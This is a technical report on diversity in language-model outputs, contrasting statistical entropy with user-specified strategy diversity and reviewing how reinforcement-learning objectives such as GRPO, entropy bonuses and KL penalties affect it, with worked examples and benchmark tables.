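# Statistical and user-specified diversity in language model output, and how reinforcement learning could optimise the second

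## What diversity means when a model answers many times

A language model answers a request, or prompt, by computing a probability for every possible next piece of text, drawing one at random according to those probabilities, and repeating until the answer ends. The same prompt can therefore produce different answers, and output diversity is the variety among them. Diversity has become more important since developers began to train models by reinforcement learning, in which a model produces many answers to a problem and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. This raises accuracy but can narrow the range of solutions the model produces. *EliteReplay* (Moussa, Lee and Kumar, 2026) summarises several earlier studies that found probability concentrating on a few behaviours the model already had.

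"Diversity" has two meanings in this report. Statistical diversity is how widely a model spreads its probability over possible answers, regardless of their content. User-specified diversity is how much the answers differ in ways the user has said matter, such as which algorithm a program uses or how an answer interprets an ambiguous question. A model can be very diverse statistically and still use the same algorithm in every answer.

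### Sampling from a policy

Researchers in reinforcement learning use the word policy for whatever chooses actions. Applied to a language model, the policy π is the model seen as a probability distribution over answers y to a prompt x. An answer is a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and its probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on everything before it:

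$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

The user of a model can sharpen or flatten this distribution without any retraining. The model first computes a raw score $u_v$, called a logit, for each token v in its vocabulary. A setting called temperature, τ, then governs how the scores become probabilities, by a formula that *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019) gives as

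$$p(v) = \frac{\exp(u_v/\tau)}{\sum_{w} \exp(u_w/\tau)}$$

If two candidate tokens have scores 2 and 1, the higher-scoring token has probability 0.88 at temperature 0.5, 0.73 at temperature 1 and 0.62 at temperature 2. Variety therefore increases with temperature, because the model samples unlikely tokens more often. Some of these tokens lead to a new approach, and others are mistakes.

### Entropy, and what it counts

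Entropy is the usual measure of how uncertain a draw is. Over complete answers it is the sequence entropy,

$$H(Y \mid x) = -\sum_{y} \pi(y \mid x)\,\log \pi(y \mid x)$$

which comes out in bits with logarithms to base 2 and in nats with natural logarithms. It is zero when one answer has all the probability, and it is largest when all answers are equally likely. Nobody can sum over every possible answer of a real model, so training software usually logs something cheaper. At each position it applies the same formula to the next-token probabilities alone,

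$$h_t = -\sum_{v} \pi(v \mid x, y_{<t})\,\log \pi(v \mid x, y_{<t})$$

and averages $h_t$ along the answer and over sampled answers. This average is the token entropy. Yu, Li and Wu (2026), in *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, point out that people call both quantities "policy entropy" although they differ. Length is one reason. Suppose a 60-token answer contains three places where the model picks evenly between two words, and everything else is certain. The sequence entropy is 3 bits and the token entropy 0.05 bits. Add 60 tokens of fixed boilerplate and the token entropy halves, while the set of possible answers has not changed in size at all.

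Entropy is hard to interpret in bits. Ecologists, who use the same formula to measure the variety of species, take the exponential of the entropy (in nats) to get an effective number, which is the number of equally common types that would give the same entropy.

$$D = e^{H}$$

With entropy H in bits, the effective number is 2 to the power H. *Entropy and Diversity* (2020), a mathematical treatment of these measures, illustrates the advantage of the effective number over entropy with an imagined plague that wipes out 90% of a million equally common species. Entropy falls by only 17%, while the effective number falls from 1,000,000 to 100,000, matching the 90% loss of species.

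The effective number has the same weakness as entropy, however, because it ignores how different the categories are from each other. A forest with ten equally common species of larch scores ten, and so does a forest with ten equally common species of quite different trees.

### Eight wordings of one method

Answers to the same question can use different strategies. A strategy here means the method by which an answer solves the problem, whatever its wording. For example, a model could use either of two strategies to count the divisors of 196. Strategy A factorises 196 as 2² × 7², so the count is (2+1) × (2+1) = 9. Strategy B lists the pairs that multiply to 196 (1 × 196, 2 × 98, 4 × 49, 7 × 28 and 14 × 14) and counts nine different numbers.

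Suppose two policies always answer correctly. Policy P uses only strategy A, which it words in eight equally likely ways. Policy Q uses strategies A and B equally often, with one fixed wording for each.

| | Policy P | Policy Q |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy over complete answers | 3 bits | 1 bit |
| Effective number of answers | 8 | 2 |
| Entropy over strategies | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| Effective number of strategies | 1 | 2 |

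P is a much more diverse policy than Q when measured by entropy over answers. But a student who wants to see a different way of doing the problem would choose Q, because even many answers from P could all use the same method.

Statistical diversity is the spread of the output distribution, measured without specifying which differences matter, and P has more of it. User-specified diversity is variation in the features that a person has said matter. If the person names strategy, Q has more. Entropy can measure both kinds. The last two rows of the table apply it after the answers have been sorted by strategy, and a person had to choose that sorting. Sequence entropy on its own adds the spread across strategies to the spread of wordings within each strategy.

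P and Q are extreme cases, constructed to make the two measures diverge. In a real model the measures may well rise and fall together, but this would need to be tested by experiment.

### Why anyone would want a second strategy

The simplest reason to want different answers is that they give the user a choice. Two correct programs can differ in how much time and memory they need, which may matter to the person who has to run or maintain the program. *DivAlgo* (Jangra and Muresan, 2026), a benchmark of algorithmic variety in code, gives the example of a programming problem with two accepted human solutions that differ in both running time and memory. One simulates the process directly on an array, while the other encodes states as bits and jumps ahead in powers of two.

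A request can also be ambiguous. Moussa and colleagues mention a database query for the "employees of a department", which could mean the people who work there now or everyone ever assigned to it. A reworded query that still returns only current employees doesn't help a user who meant the second reading.

Variety can help on hard problems, where a user or an automated system makes many attempts and keeps whichever one works. If an attempt fails because its method does not suit the problem, other wordings of that method will fail too. Suppose A and B each have an even chance of suiting a new problem, independently of each other, and that a suitable method always succeeds. Eight attempts by P, which uses only A, then solve the problem with probability 0.5. Eight attempts by Q, which uses each method half the time, solve it with probability of about 0.75. The benefit depends on B being a decent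 method. If A always works and B never does, P is right on every attempt and Q on half of them, so variety lowers accuracy for anyone who asks only once.

Sometimes a model is right to give the same answer every time. Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues (2025), whose *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* is the source of the question about 196, sort requests by the kind of difference a user would find meaningful. If the user asks for the largest Spanish-speaking country, no difference between answers is useful. If the user asks how many divisors 196 has, the final answer should stay at nine and only the method should vary. Jain and colleagues also warn that a system that pursues variety indiscriminately could misrepresent historical events when answering encyclopedia-style questions.

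### Descriptors

People can specify which differences they want with a descriptor, a function b that maps each solution y to the features on which solutions should differ. For the divisor problem, b(y) could have just two values, "factorises" and "lists pairs".

The idea comes from search algorithms in engineering and evolutionary computation. In *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, Mouret and Clune (2015) ask the user for a performance measure f(x), such as a robot's speed, and, separately, for dimensions of interest, such as the robot's height, weight and energy use per metre. The descriptor b(x) is the list of those three numbers. Their algorithm, MAP-Elites, looks for the fastest robot of each kind, so it compares heavy robots only with other heavy robots. The separation matters because a descriptor does not measure quality, and even a wrong answer can have a very unusual one.

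The method has since spread to reinforcement learning. In *Repulsive Population Policy Gradients for Behaviorally Diverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hedayatian, Shah and colleagues (2026) say that the descriptor "specifies which aspects of behavior should distinguish the solutions". The features of a language model's output are often harder to determine than a robot's weight. For database queries, Moussa and colleagues combine a second language model's label for the general approach with structural facts that a program extracts from the query, such as whether it joins tables or nests one query inside another.

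A descriptor also determines how finely to count strategies. If someone split strategy A into answers that factorise 196 as 4 × 49 and answers that start from 14², P might then count as having two strategies. Calculation can't settle whether that split is right, because it depends on what the user wants the variety for.

### Scoring a set of answers

Sorting answers into separate boxes suits strategies that are clearly distinct. Where the differences are a matter of degree, researchers often use the Vendi score, which Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, derived from the ecologists' effective number. The user supplies a similarity function that gives 1 for a pair of identical items and 0 for a pair with nothing in common. For n answers, the similarities of all pairs form an n × n matrix K. The eigenvalues λ₁, …, λₙ of K/n are non-negative and sum to one (the similarity function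 must meet a technical condition, positive semidefiniteness, for this to hold), so they can go into the entropy formula in the place of probabilities:

$$\mathrm{VS} = \exp\Big(-\sum_{i=1}^{n} \lambda_i \log \lambda_i\Big)$$

The score runs from 1, when all the answers are identical, to n, when no two have anything in common. Eight answers from P, one in each wording, score 8 if similarity means "same wording", because K has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so every eigenvalue of K/8 is 1/8. The same answers score 1 if similarity means "same strategy", because K consists entirely of ones, so one eigenvalue of K/8 is 1 and the rest are 0. Eight answers from Q, four of each kind, score 2 under both definitions. Partial similarity gives values in between. For example, one answer by A and one by B score about 1.75 if their similarity is set at 0.5 because both use multiplication.

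The Vendi score can measure statistical or user-specified diversity, depending on the similarity function. Jangra and Muresan use it to estimate the number of distinct algorithms in a set of programs, with a similarity measure trained for that purpose. *Know Thy Reasoner* (2026) applies the score to sets of answers to the same question and cautions that a high score can also come from answers that fail in different ways. Friedman and Dieng advise pairing the score with a measure of quality.

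Pass@k is a measure of success, though researchers often use it as a stand-in for diversity. It is the probability that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, estimate it by drawing n answers, where n is at least k, and counting the c correct ones:

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

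The fraction is the chance that k answers picked from the n are all wrong. With 3 correct answers out of 10, pass@2 is 1 − 21/45, or 0.53. The simpler formula 1 − (1 − c/n)^k gives 0.51 here, and Chen and colleagues show that it is biased. Their early code model, Codex, solved 28.8% of a set of programming problems with one sample per problem and 70.2% with a hundred. A smaller version did best at temperature 0.2 with one sample and 0.8 with a hundred, which fits the idea that variety helps when there are many samples.

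Yet P and Q both have a pass@k of 1 for every k. Moussa and colleagues make the general objection that pass@k measures only whether at least one sample is correct, not whether the correct samples differ. They therefore also report U@k, the expected number of distinct strategies among the correct answers in k samples. U@2 is 1 for P and 1.5 for Q.

### Reinforcement learning with a verifier

For mathematics and code, developers can often write a verifier, a program that checks the final answer and returns a reward of 1 or 0. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a widely used way to train on such rewards. Earlier practice used a second large network to estimate how good an answer should be. GRPO instead compares answers to the same prompt.

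The model first samples a group of G answers, and each answer i receives a reward $r_i$. The training program then computes the answer's advantage, its reward relative to the group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

With two correct answers out of eight, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Updating the model's parameters then makes tokens in the correct answers more likely and tokens in the wrong ones less likely. If all eight answers are correct, every advantage is zero and the rewards do not change the model. Dividing by the standard deviation gives more weight to questions on which the answers are nearly all right or nearly all wrong, which the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes as a bias. A single correct answer among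 eight has an advantage of 2.65, compared with 1 for each correct answer when half are correct.

Within a group, a correct answer gets the same advantage whether it uses method A or method B, because the advantage calculation doesn't include strategy.

The quantity that training maximises has two parts. With $\rho_{i,t}$ for the probability of token t of answer i under the updated policy, divided by its probability under the policy that generated the answer, it is

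$$J = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{|y_i|}\sum_{t}\min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_{i,t},1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)A_i\big)\right] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

The first part favours answers with high advantage, and the clipping removes the gain from moving a token's probability too far in one update. The second part is the KL penalty, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

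$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \sum_{y}\pi(y \mid x)\log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

The KL penalty is zero when the policy equals the reference model, usually the model before reinforcement learning, and grows as the policy moves away from that model. The coefficient β sets the penalty's strength. *DeepSeekMath* estimates the divergence token by token from the sampled answers, and its experiments used β = 0.04 with groups of 64 answers.

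The reference model usually has more variety than the trained one, so the penalty seems likely to protect diversity, and some evidence supports this. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) analysed path-finding on a graph as a simplified form of planning. Without the penalty, the model kept losing variety even after it had reached perfect accuracy on its training problems. The penalty preserved variety but reduced accuracy somewhat.

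But the divergence is a statistical quantity, so it can penalise losing a strategy less than losing alternative wordings. Suppose the reference model gives sixteen answers with equal probability, eight wordings of strategy A and eight of strategy B. Policy P drops B and keeps all eight wordings of A, which gives a divergence of log 2, or 1 bit. Policy Q keeps both strategies but only one wording of each, which gives a divergence of log 8, or 3 bits, three times the penalty for P.

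## What entropy measured during maths training

When reinforcement learning makes a model better at mathematics, its token entropy usually falls. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, followed 11 models through 2,400 training steps, with nothing in the objective to hold entropy up. The first 200 steps accounted on average for 73% of the fall in entropy and 76% of the gain in accuracy. A simple curve described accuracy R at token entropy H:

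$$R = -a\,e^{H} + b$$

The constants a and b depend on the model and its training data. On this curve, accuracy rises as entropy falls, reaching its maximum, b − a, when entropy is zero. Cui and colleagues caution that the curve may not be universal, since different patterns have appeared in studies with other models or data.

The curve doesn't show what the model loses as its entropy falls. The model may have stopped making mistakes, settled on fixed wordings, or dropped a method that a student would have liked to see. Yu and colleagues split the entropy into parts to tell these cases apart.

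### Splitting the entropy of an answer

Let Y be a complete answer to one problem and R the verifier's result, 1 for right and 0 for wrong. The chain rule of entropy gives the joint entropy of Y and R in two ways:

$$H(Y) + H(R \mid Y) = H(R) + H(Y \mid R)$$

The verifier always gives the same result for the same answer, so H(R | Y) is zero. Write p for the probability of a right answer and h(p) = −p log p − (1−p) log(1−p) for the entropy of R. Then

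$$H(Y) = h(p) + (1-p)\,H(Y \mid R=0) + p\,H(Y \mid R=1)$$

The first term is uncertainty about whether the model succeeds. It is largest when the model is right half the time and zero when it is always right or always wrong. The second term is variety among failures, and the third is variety among successes.

A right final answer can follow from faulty reasoning, so Yu and colleagues next divide the successes by whether the reasoning is valid (V = 1) or not (V = 0). With v for the valid share of successes,

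$$H(Y \mid R=1) = h(v) + (1-v)\,H(Y \mid R=1,V=0) + v\,H(Y \mid R=1,V=1)$$

The last step sorts the valid successes by strategy, Z. Each answer has exactly one strategy, so the chain rule applies again:

$$H(Y \mid R=1,V=1) = H(Z \mid R=1,V=1) + H(Y \mid Z,R=1,V=1)$$

Here the first term is variety between strategies, and the second is the average variety of wording within a strategy.

The divisor problem shows why the split matters. Suppose a model solves it correctly half the time. When it is wrong, it writes one of 16 equally likely texts. When it is right, its reasoning is always valid, and it uses strategy A (factorising) and strategy B (listing pairs) equally often, each in four equally likely wordings. After training, the model is always right and uses either both strategies or only A.

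| Contribution to sequence entropy, in bits | Before training | After, with A and B in four wordings each | After, with A alone in eight wordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty over success | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Variety among failures | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Variety between strategies | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Variety of wording within a strategy | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Total | 4.5 | 3 | 3 |

Sequence entropy falls by 1.5 bits in both models, but only one of them can still show strategy B to a student.

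Token entropy splits more simply because it is an average over answers:

$$H_{\text{tok}} = p\,H_{\text{tok}}^{\text{right}} + (1-p)\,H_{\text{tok}}^{\text{wrong}}$$

### Six training objectives, two model sizes

Yu and colleagues trained the 3-billion- and 7-billion-parameter versions (3B and 7B) of the open model Qwen2.5 on the same 8,000 mathematics problems. Each run made one pass through the problems, sampled eight responses to each, and based the reward only on each response's final answer. They ran each combination of model and training objective once, with one random seed.

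The six objectives were GRPO and five related ones. DAPO changes GRPO's clipping and choice of problems. Clip-Cov and KL-Cov, both from Cui and colleagues, restrain the token updates that reduce entropy most. EP-GRPO scales advantages by the model's uncertainty, and GTPO limits the rise in entropy that comes from penalising confident answers.

Yu and colleagues measured strategies by sampling answers to the same 200 problems before, during and after training. A language model judged whether the reasoning was valid, and human auditors checked how the answers were sorted by strategy. Strategy retention is the effective number of strategies among valid successes, as a percentage of its value before training. The table shows it beside results on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems. Accuracy is measured with the model always picking its most likely next token.

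| Objective | 3B accuracy | 3B pass@64 | 3B retention | 7B accuracy | 7B pass@64 | 7B retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 48.6 | 92.8 | 100 | 36.0 | 94.8 | 100 |
| GRPO | 63.8 | 93.0 | 94.2 | 71.8 | 93.0 | 89.6 |
| DAPO | 64.4 | 91.2 | 91.1 | 77.2 | 92.6 | 88.8 |
| Clip-Cov | 65.4 | 93.2 | 96.0 | 72.8 | – | 93.5 |
| KL-Cov | 62.6 | 93.6 | 94.8 | 68.6 | 94.0 | 92.3 |
| EP-GRPO | 61.4 | 93.2 | 99.9 | 73.2 | 94.8 | 96.2 |
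| GTPO | 61.0 | 85.6 | 83.7 | 71.0 | 89.6 | 85.9 |

The objectives' ranking by entropy did not match their ranking by accuracy. GTPO drove token entropy almost to zero early in training, yet its MATH500 accuracy was within three points of GRPO's at both model sizes. At 3B, Clip-Cov finished with one of the lowest entropies and the best average over five benchmarks (27.75%), while KL-Cov kept more entropy and averaged 23.35%. At 7B, KL-Cov had the best average.

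Some of this disorder may be noise. Two of the five benchmarks have only 30 problems each, so a single problem changes the score by more than three points. Each run used one seed, so the variation between repeats is unknown. Late in training, the 7B Clip-Cov run's answers reached the length limit without giving a final result, and its accuracy fell to 0.2%, so the table uses an earlier checkpoint.

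The result is compatible with Cui and colleagues' fitted curve, because that curve follows a single run over time, while Yu and colleagues compare the end points of different objectives. But even within a run, accuracy can rise without entropy falling. In *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025) added an entropy term that switched on whenever entropy dropped below its starting level. Entropy then stayed near that level, while accuracy on a competition benchmark kept rising and ended higher than in the run without the term. The rank correlation between entropy and average accuracy in their experiments ranged from −0.89 on a coding benchmark to 0.63 on a test of following instructions.

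### What the model lost

Wrong answers had higher token entropy than right ones at all 12 end points (six objectives at two sizes). That comparison mixes different problems, since a model's failures tend to come from harder ones. Yu and colleagues therefore repeated it on the 40 to 57 problems per end point that had at least eight right and eight wrong answers. Wrong answers still had higher entropy in all 12 cases, and the 95% confidence interval excluded equality in all but the two GTPO runs.

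Token entropy can therefore fall just because a model is right more often. If wrong answers averaged 0.4 nats per token and right ones 0.2, raising the success rate from 25% to 75% would lower token entropy from 0.35 to 0.25, even if both averages stayed the same.

Some loss of entropy is desirable. *BODHI* (2026) examined 5,000 corridor positions in mazes, where the correct path allows only one next move. Models trained by reinforcement learning had significantly lower entropy there than comparison models trained by distillation (on another model's outputs). The reinforcement-learning models' outputs also varied less in meaning elsewhere, as measured by a judge model that sorted 128 continuations of each of 200 partial answers.

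The Qwen2.5 runs lost some strategies, but not many. GTPO retained the smallest share at both sizes (83.7% at 3B and 85.9% at 7B), and EP-GRPO retained the largest (99.9% and 96.2%). Retention can be high simply because a model had few strategies to begin with. For example, a model that starts with an effective 1.25 strategies per problem retains 80% even if it ends with only one.

*DyJR* (2026) found a much steeper loss. It sampled 16 answers to each of 50 problems and had a language model group them by mathematical strategy. Qwen3-4B used at least two strategies on 78% of the problems before GRPO and on 12% after. The count included coherent strategies that led to wrong answers, so some of the lost strategies may have been ones that did not work. The models and training settings also differed from those of Yu and colleagues, so it is hard to say how much of the gap between the two results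 comes from how diversity was measured.

Objectives that kept more strategies tended to produce higher pass@64. The rank correlation was 0.81 at 3B and 1.00 at 7B, but it was calculated from only six methods at 3B and five at 7B. Four of the six methods at 3B are within 0.6 points of each other on pass@64, so the pattern there depends heavily on the other two, DAPO and GTPO. Yu and colleagues call the association exploratory. Retention did not predict accuracy on a single attempt. At 7B, DAPO kept slightly fewer strategies than GRPO but was 5.4 points more accurate.

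GTPO had very low entropy, the lowest retention and the lowest pass@64 at both sizes, so a near-total loss of entropy may be a useful warning. Evidence on smaller differences in entropy is mixed. Jin and colleagues found that response diversity rose and fell with entropy during training. However, *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) found that, in a question-answering experiment, GRPO had the lowest token entropy of the methods compared but the highest functional diversity (differences a user would consider meaningful).

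### The covariance rule

Cui and colleagues explain the fall in entropy by what happens at a single position in an answer. A training update changes each token's logit by a small amount $\Delta u_v$. A token gains probability if its logit rises by more than the probability-weighted average change, $\overline{\Delta u}$:

$$\Delta \pi(v) \approx \pi(v)\,\big(\Delta u_v - \overline{\Delta u}\big)$$

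Putting this into the entropy formula gives the covariance rule,

$$\Delta h \approx -\sum_v \pi(v)\,\big(\Delta u_v - \overline{\Delta u}\big)\log \pi(v) = -\,\mathrm{Cov}_{v\sim\pi}\big(\log \pi(v),\, \Delta u_v\big)$$

Entropy falls when training mostly favours tokens that were already likely. For example, if two tokens have probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, raising the more likely token's logit by 0.1 lowers entropy by about 0.02 nats, and raising the other token's logit by 0.1 increases it by about the same amount.

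In simplified forms of the training algorithm, a token's logit change depends on its advantage. Entropy therefore falls when training rewards a likely token or penalises a rare one, and rises when training rewards a rare one. Cui and colleagues found that the covariance between a token's probability and its logit change stayed mostly positive throughout training, which explains the steady decline in entropy.

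Yu and colleagues tested the rule on 44 intervals between saved checkpoints, from the 11 runs that did not break down. It gave the correct direction of entropy change in 42, and the median error in the size of the change was 12.7%. The test used the logit changes that had occurred between checkpoints, so it confirms that the approximation holds over long intervals but does not show whether the rule can forecast entropy from the rewards before an update.

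The rule contains only probabilities and logit changes, so it does not measure whether the lost variety was useful. Suppose the two tokens above are "Factorise" and "List", which open strategies A and B. If they were "So" and "Thus" instead, the same update would give the same covariance and the same loss of entropy, but it would not make the model less likely to use strategy B.

Sorting by reward shows more precisely where the covariance lies. In wrong answers, the tokens in roughly the top 1% by covariance supplied 70.4% to 99.3% of the positive total, compared with 4.6% to 18.2% in right answers. For GTPO, ties brought in many more tokens. Yu and colleagues did not sort the covariance by strategy or measure the variety of wording within strategies, so their experiments measure only part of the decomposition.

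### Adding entropy to the objective

The most direct way to counter the fall in entropy is an entropy bonus, a term in the training objective proportional to token entropy. *DyJR* compared this with its own method, which stores recent correct answers and penalises the model for drifting away from them. On six mathematics benchmarks, GRPO averaged 29.8%, GRPO with an entropy bonus 29.7%, and the method with stored answers 34.1%. The bonus result comes from a single run, and the paper does not give the bonus's strength, so a different setting might have done better. A variable bonus, tested separately, reached 30.3%.

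*Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports that an entropy bonus reduced average accuracy from 57.4% to 50.4% in a 14B model and from 48.6% to 23.3% in a 32B model.

To find the reason, they examined individual tokens. At the start of training, the 1% of tokens with the highest entropy were mostly mathematical function terms such as "sqrt" and "times", or formatting such as line breaks. The 1% with the lowest probability included "But", "Wait", "Perhaps" and "Alternatively", which often mark a change of direction in the reasoning. With GRPO, the model became less likely to choose such words when their probability was low, while the entropy bonus also made irrelevant words like "cost" and "fine" more likely.

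Their method, Lp-Reg, filters out the least likely tokens as noise, then keeps the penalty for wrong answers from eliminating the remaining low-probability tokens. It reached 60.2% with the 14B model. When Huang and colleagues gave the same protection to the 1% of tokens with the highest entropy, performance did not improve and entropy still collapsed.

But not all high-entropy tokens are formatting. Earlier work treated the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy as forks in the reasoning and trained only on those. In tests by Huang and colleagues, that approach roughly matched GRPO at 14B and beat it by two points at 32B. A "Wait" also doesn't guarantee a new strategy, since a model can write it, check its arithmetic and continue with the same method.

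### Entropy on correct answers only

In *Diversity-Aware Policy Optimization for Large Language Model Reasoning*, Yao, Cheng and colleagues (2025) argue for encouraging entropy. They first sampled 16 answers to each of 500 problems from each of 12 existing models. They measured diversity as the share of equations in those answers that were distinct, and compared it with "potential", the share of a model's first-attempt failures that it solved at least once in the 16 samples. Among models with first-attempt accuracy above 40%, diversity explained 81% of the variance in potential. Among weaker models, the relationship was not significant.

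Potential matters for GRPO because the algorithm learns only from groups that contain both right and wrong answers. But Yao and colleagues measured it without training the 12 models further, so the correlation does not show that the more diverse models would improve more. Distinct equations are also an imperfect sign of distinct strategies, because two people using the same method can write different intermediate steps.

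Their training method adds an entropy-based term to the GRPO objective and leaves the reward unchanged. The term is

$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\left[-\,\mathbb{1}(r=1)\,\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\rho_t \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right]$$

where r is the accuracy reward, T the answer's length and $\rho_t$ the same probability ratio as in GRPO. The indicator 𝟙(r=1) is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The term therefore acts on every token of the correct answers and on no token of the wrong ones. It pushes a sampled token's probability up if that probability is below 1/e, about 37%, and down if it is above. Yao and colleagues left out wrong answers because raising unlikely tokens there would encourage more varied mistakes.

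Plain GRPO averaged 62.2% accuracy on four benchmarks. Adding the term for correct answers only, with λ = 0.01, raised this to 64.4%. The 3.5% improvement in the paper's abstract is relative. Applying the term to all answers gave 63.2%, and increasing λ to 0.05 on correct answers gave 61.7%.

*The Illusion of Diversity* (Fu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) derives a similar design from the entropy of complete answers, −Σ π(y) log π(y), but includes only correct answers in the sum. In the notation of the decomposition, this equals p H(Y | R=1) − p log p, so it can increase through higher accuracy as well as greater variety among correct answers. In practice, the method raises the probability of every correct answer in the sample and gives the largest push to the least likely. The table shows average accuracy in each study. The benchmarks differ between studies, so only figures in the same row can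 be meaningfully compared.

| Study and model | GRPO | Entropy term on all answers | Entropy term on correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yao and colleagues, 7B | 62.2 | 63.2 | 64.4 |
| Fu and colleagues, 1.5B | 48.4 | 48.7 | 50.6 |
| Fu and colleagues, 7B | 58.9 | 59.2 | 61.1 |
| *DyJR*, 4B | 29.8 | 29.7 | – |
| Huang and colleagues, 14B | 57.4 | 50.4 | – |
| Huang and colleagues, 32B | 48.6 | 23.3 | – |

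Restricting the term to correct answers helped in all three direct comparisons. The restriction stops the term from rewarding variety among wrong answers, but the term still does not distinguish different strategies from different wordings.

The number of strategies can still increase as a side effect. Fu and colleagues took 441 problems that both their model and the GRPO model could solve, and drew eight correct answers per problem from each model. They then grouped the answers by strategy, using an automatic method checked against human judgements. Their model averaged 2.68 strategies per problem, compared with 2.31 for the GRPO model. Higher accuracy can't explain the difference, because both models contributed the same number of correct answers. They did not run this test on the model with the ordinary entropy bonus, so it is unclear how much the restriction to correct answers contributed.

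Yao and colleagues measured the share of distinct equations but did not count strategies. That share was 92.3% before training, and after training it was 79.3% with their term and 75.0% without it. As an example of variety, they print two solutions to a pair of logarithm equations. Both simplify the equations in the same way, but then one uses the fact that log_x(y) and log_y(x) are reciprocals, while the other applies the change-of-base formula and substitutes. A teacher might count these as one method or two. Yao and colleagues acknowledge in their conclusion that their term captures statistical variation, whereas a user may want one algebraic and one arithmetic solution. They say that training for this would require an explicit model of the diversity the user has in mind.

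## Which differences people regard as meaningful

A model of the diversity a user wants could start from the type of request. Jain and colleagues' taxonomy has eight categories, each with its own form of functional diversity.

| Kind of request | Example | Difference that counts |
|---|---|---|
| One correct answer | The largest Spanish-speaking country | None |
| Several correct answers | Any one Spanish-speaking country | A different correct answer |
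| Random choice | Roll an imaginary die | A different option |
| Problem with one solution | How many divisors 196 has | A different strategy |
| Open-ended problem or design | A comfortable room that uses little energy | A different solution or strategy |
| Encyclopedia question | Why Isaac Newton is famous | A different factual perspective |
| Creative writing | A riddle | Different creative elements, such as theme, genre or tone |
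| Advice or opinion | A good Mother's Day gift | A different view |

The category supplies the descriptor, but this is only a guess at which differences the user cares about. Jain and colleagues accept that a request may fit several categories or none. A request for practical guidance, for example, could call for different solutions or different opinions. A user may also want something the category leaves out, such as a shorter explanation of the same method.

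Jain and colleagues count the different answers in a set by linking every pair that a judge calls equivalent, then counting the resulting groups. If answer 1 matches answer 2, and answer 2 matches answer 3, all three form one group, even if the judge considers 1 and 3 different. The count can therefore be too low when an answer matches two others that differ from each other.

### What the annotators judged

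Jain and colleagues tested the categories on 22 professional annotators, who labelled pairs of answers from GPT-4o as "same" or "different". Eleven followed a general instruction to mark two answers as different if a user would probably find them meaningfully different. The other eleven saw the definition for the prompt's category. The results cover 105 pairs. Each of the seven categories had five prompts, and each prompt had three pairs, each produced in a different way.

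The majority verdicts of the two groups had a rank correlation of 0.90, so the categories largely matched what people noticed without them. The correlation was lowest for creative writing, at 0.61, where annotators in the general group also agreed least with each other, on 74% of labels compared with 90% overall.

The study's design may have made agreement easier. Two of the three methods for producing pairs prompted GPT-4o to create the kind of difference that the taxonomy names. Both groups had also practised on eight example pairs, whose labels two of the researchers and all the language-model judges had agreed on.

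These results exclude maths problems because Jain and colleagues discarded the labels for 15 pairs of maths solutions after several annotators said they lacked the mathematics to understand the answers. The study therefore did not test whether people regard two strategies for the same problem as meaningfully different. People also checked strategy labels for Yu and colleagues and for Fu and colleagues, but they were testing whether the sorting was accurate, not whether users care about the difference.

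For the remaining seven categories, Jain and colleagues compared the general group's majority vote with several automatic measures. Vocabulary diversity is the share of words that two answers do not have in common. Embedding diversity uses a model that turns each text into a list of numbers, or embedding, so that texts with similar content get similar numbers. Compression diversity uses the fact that two similar texts, joined together, compress into a smaller file than two dissimilar ones. Another measure used a classifier that Zhang, Diddee and colleagues (2025) trained in *NOVELTYBENCH* to recognise distinct answers. Three language models also acted as judges, each with the definition for the prompt's category.

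| Measure | All seven categories | One correct answer | Several correct answers | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary diversity | 0.63 | 0.25 | 0.51 | 0.70 |
| Embedding diversity | 0.78 | 0.43 | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| Compression diversity | 0.28 | 0.06 | 0.62 | 0.19 |
| Classifier by Zhang and colleagues | 0.60 | 0.37 | 0.13 | 0.66 |
| GPT-4o as judge | 0.90 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.74 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as judge | 0.92 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
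| Claude 4 Sonnet as judge | 0.94 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.87 |

These rank correlations come from the paper's results table. The introduction gives slightly different figures of 0.93 for the judges, 0.81 for embedding diversity and 0.67 for vocabulary diversity.

The general measures did badly on questions with one correct answer. In one example, the question is which project won a software award in 2014. One answer names Apache Hadoop and the other names the Eclipse Project. The two sentences share many words and much of their subject matter, but at most one can be right. A judge that compares only the final answers can easily tell them apart.

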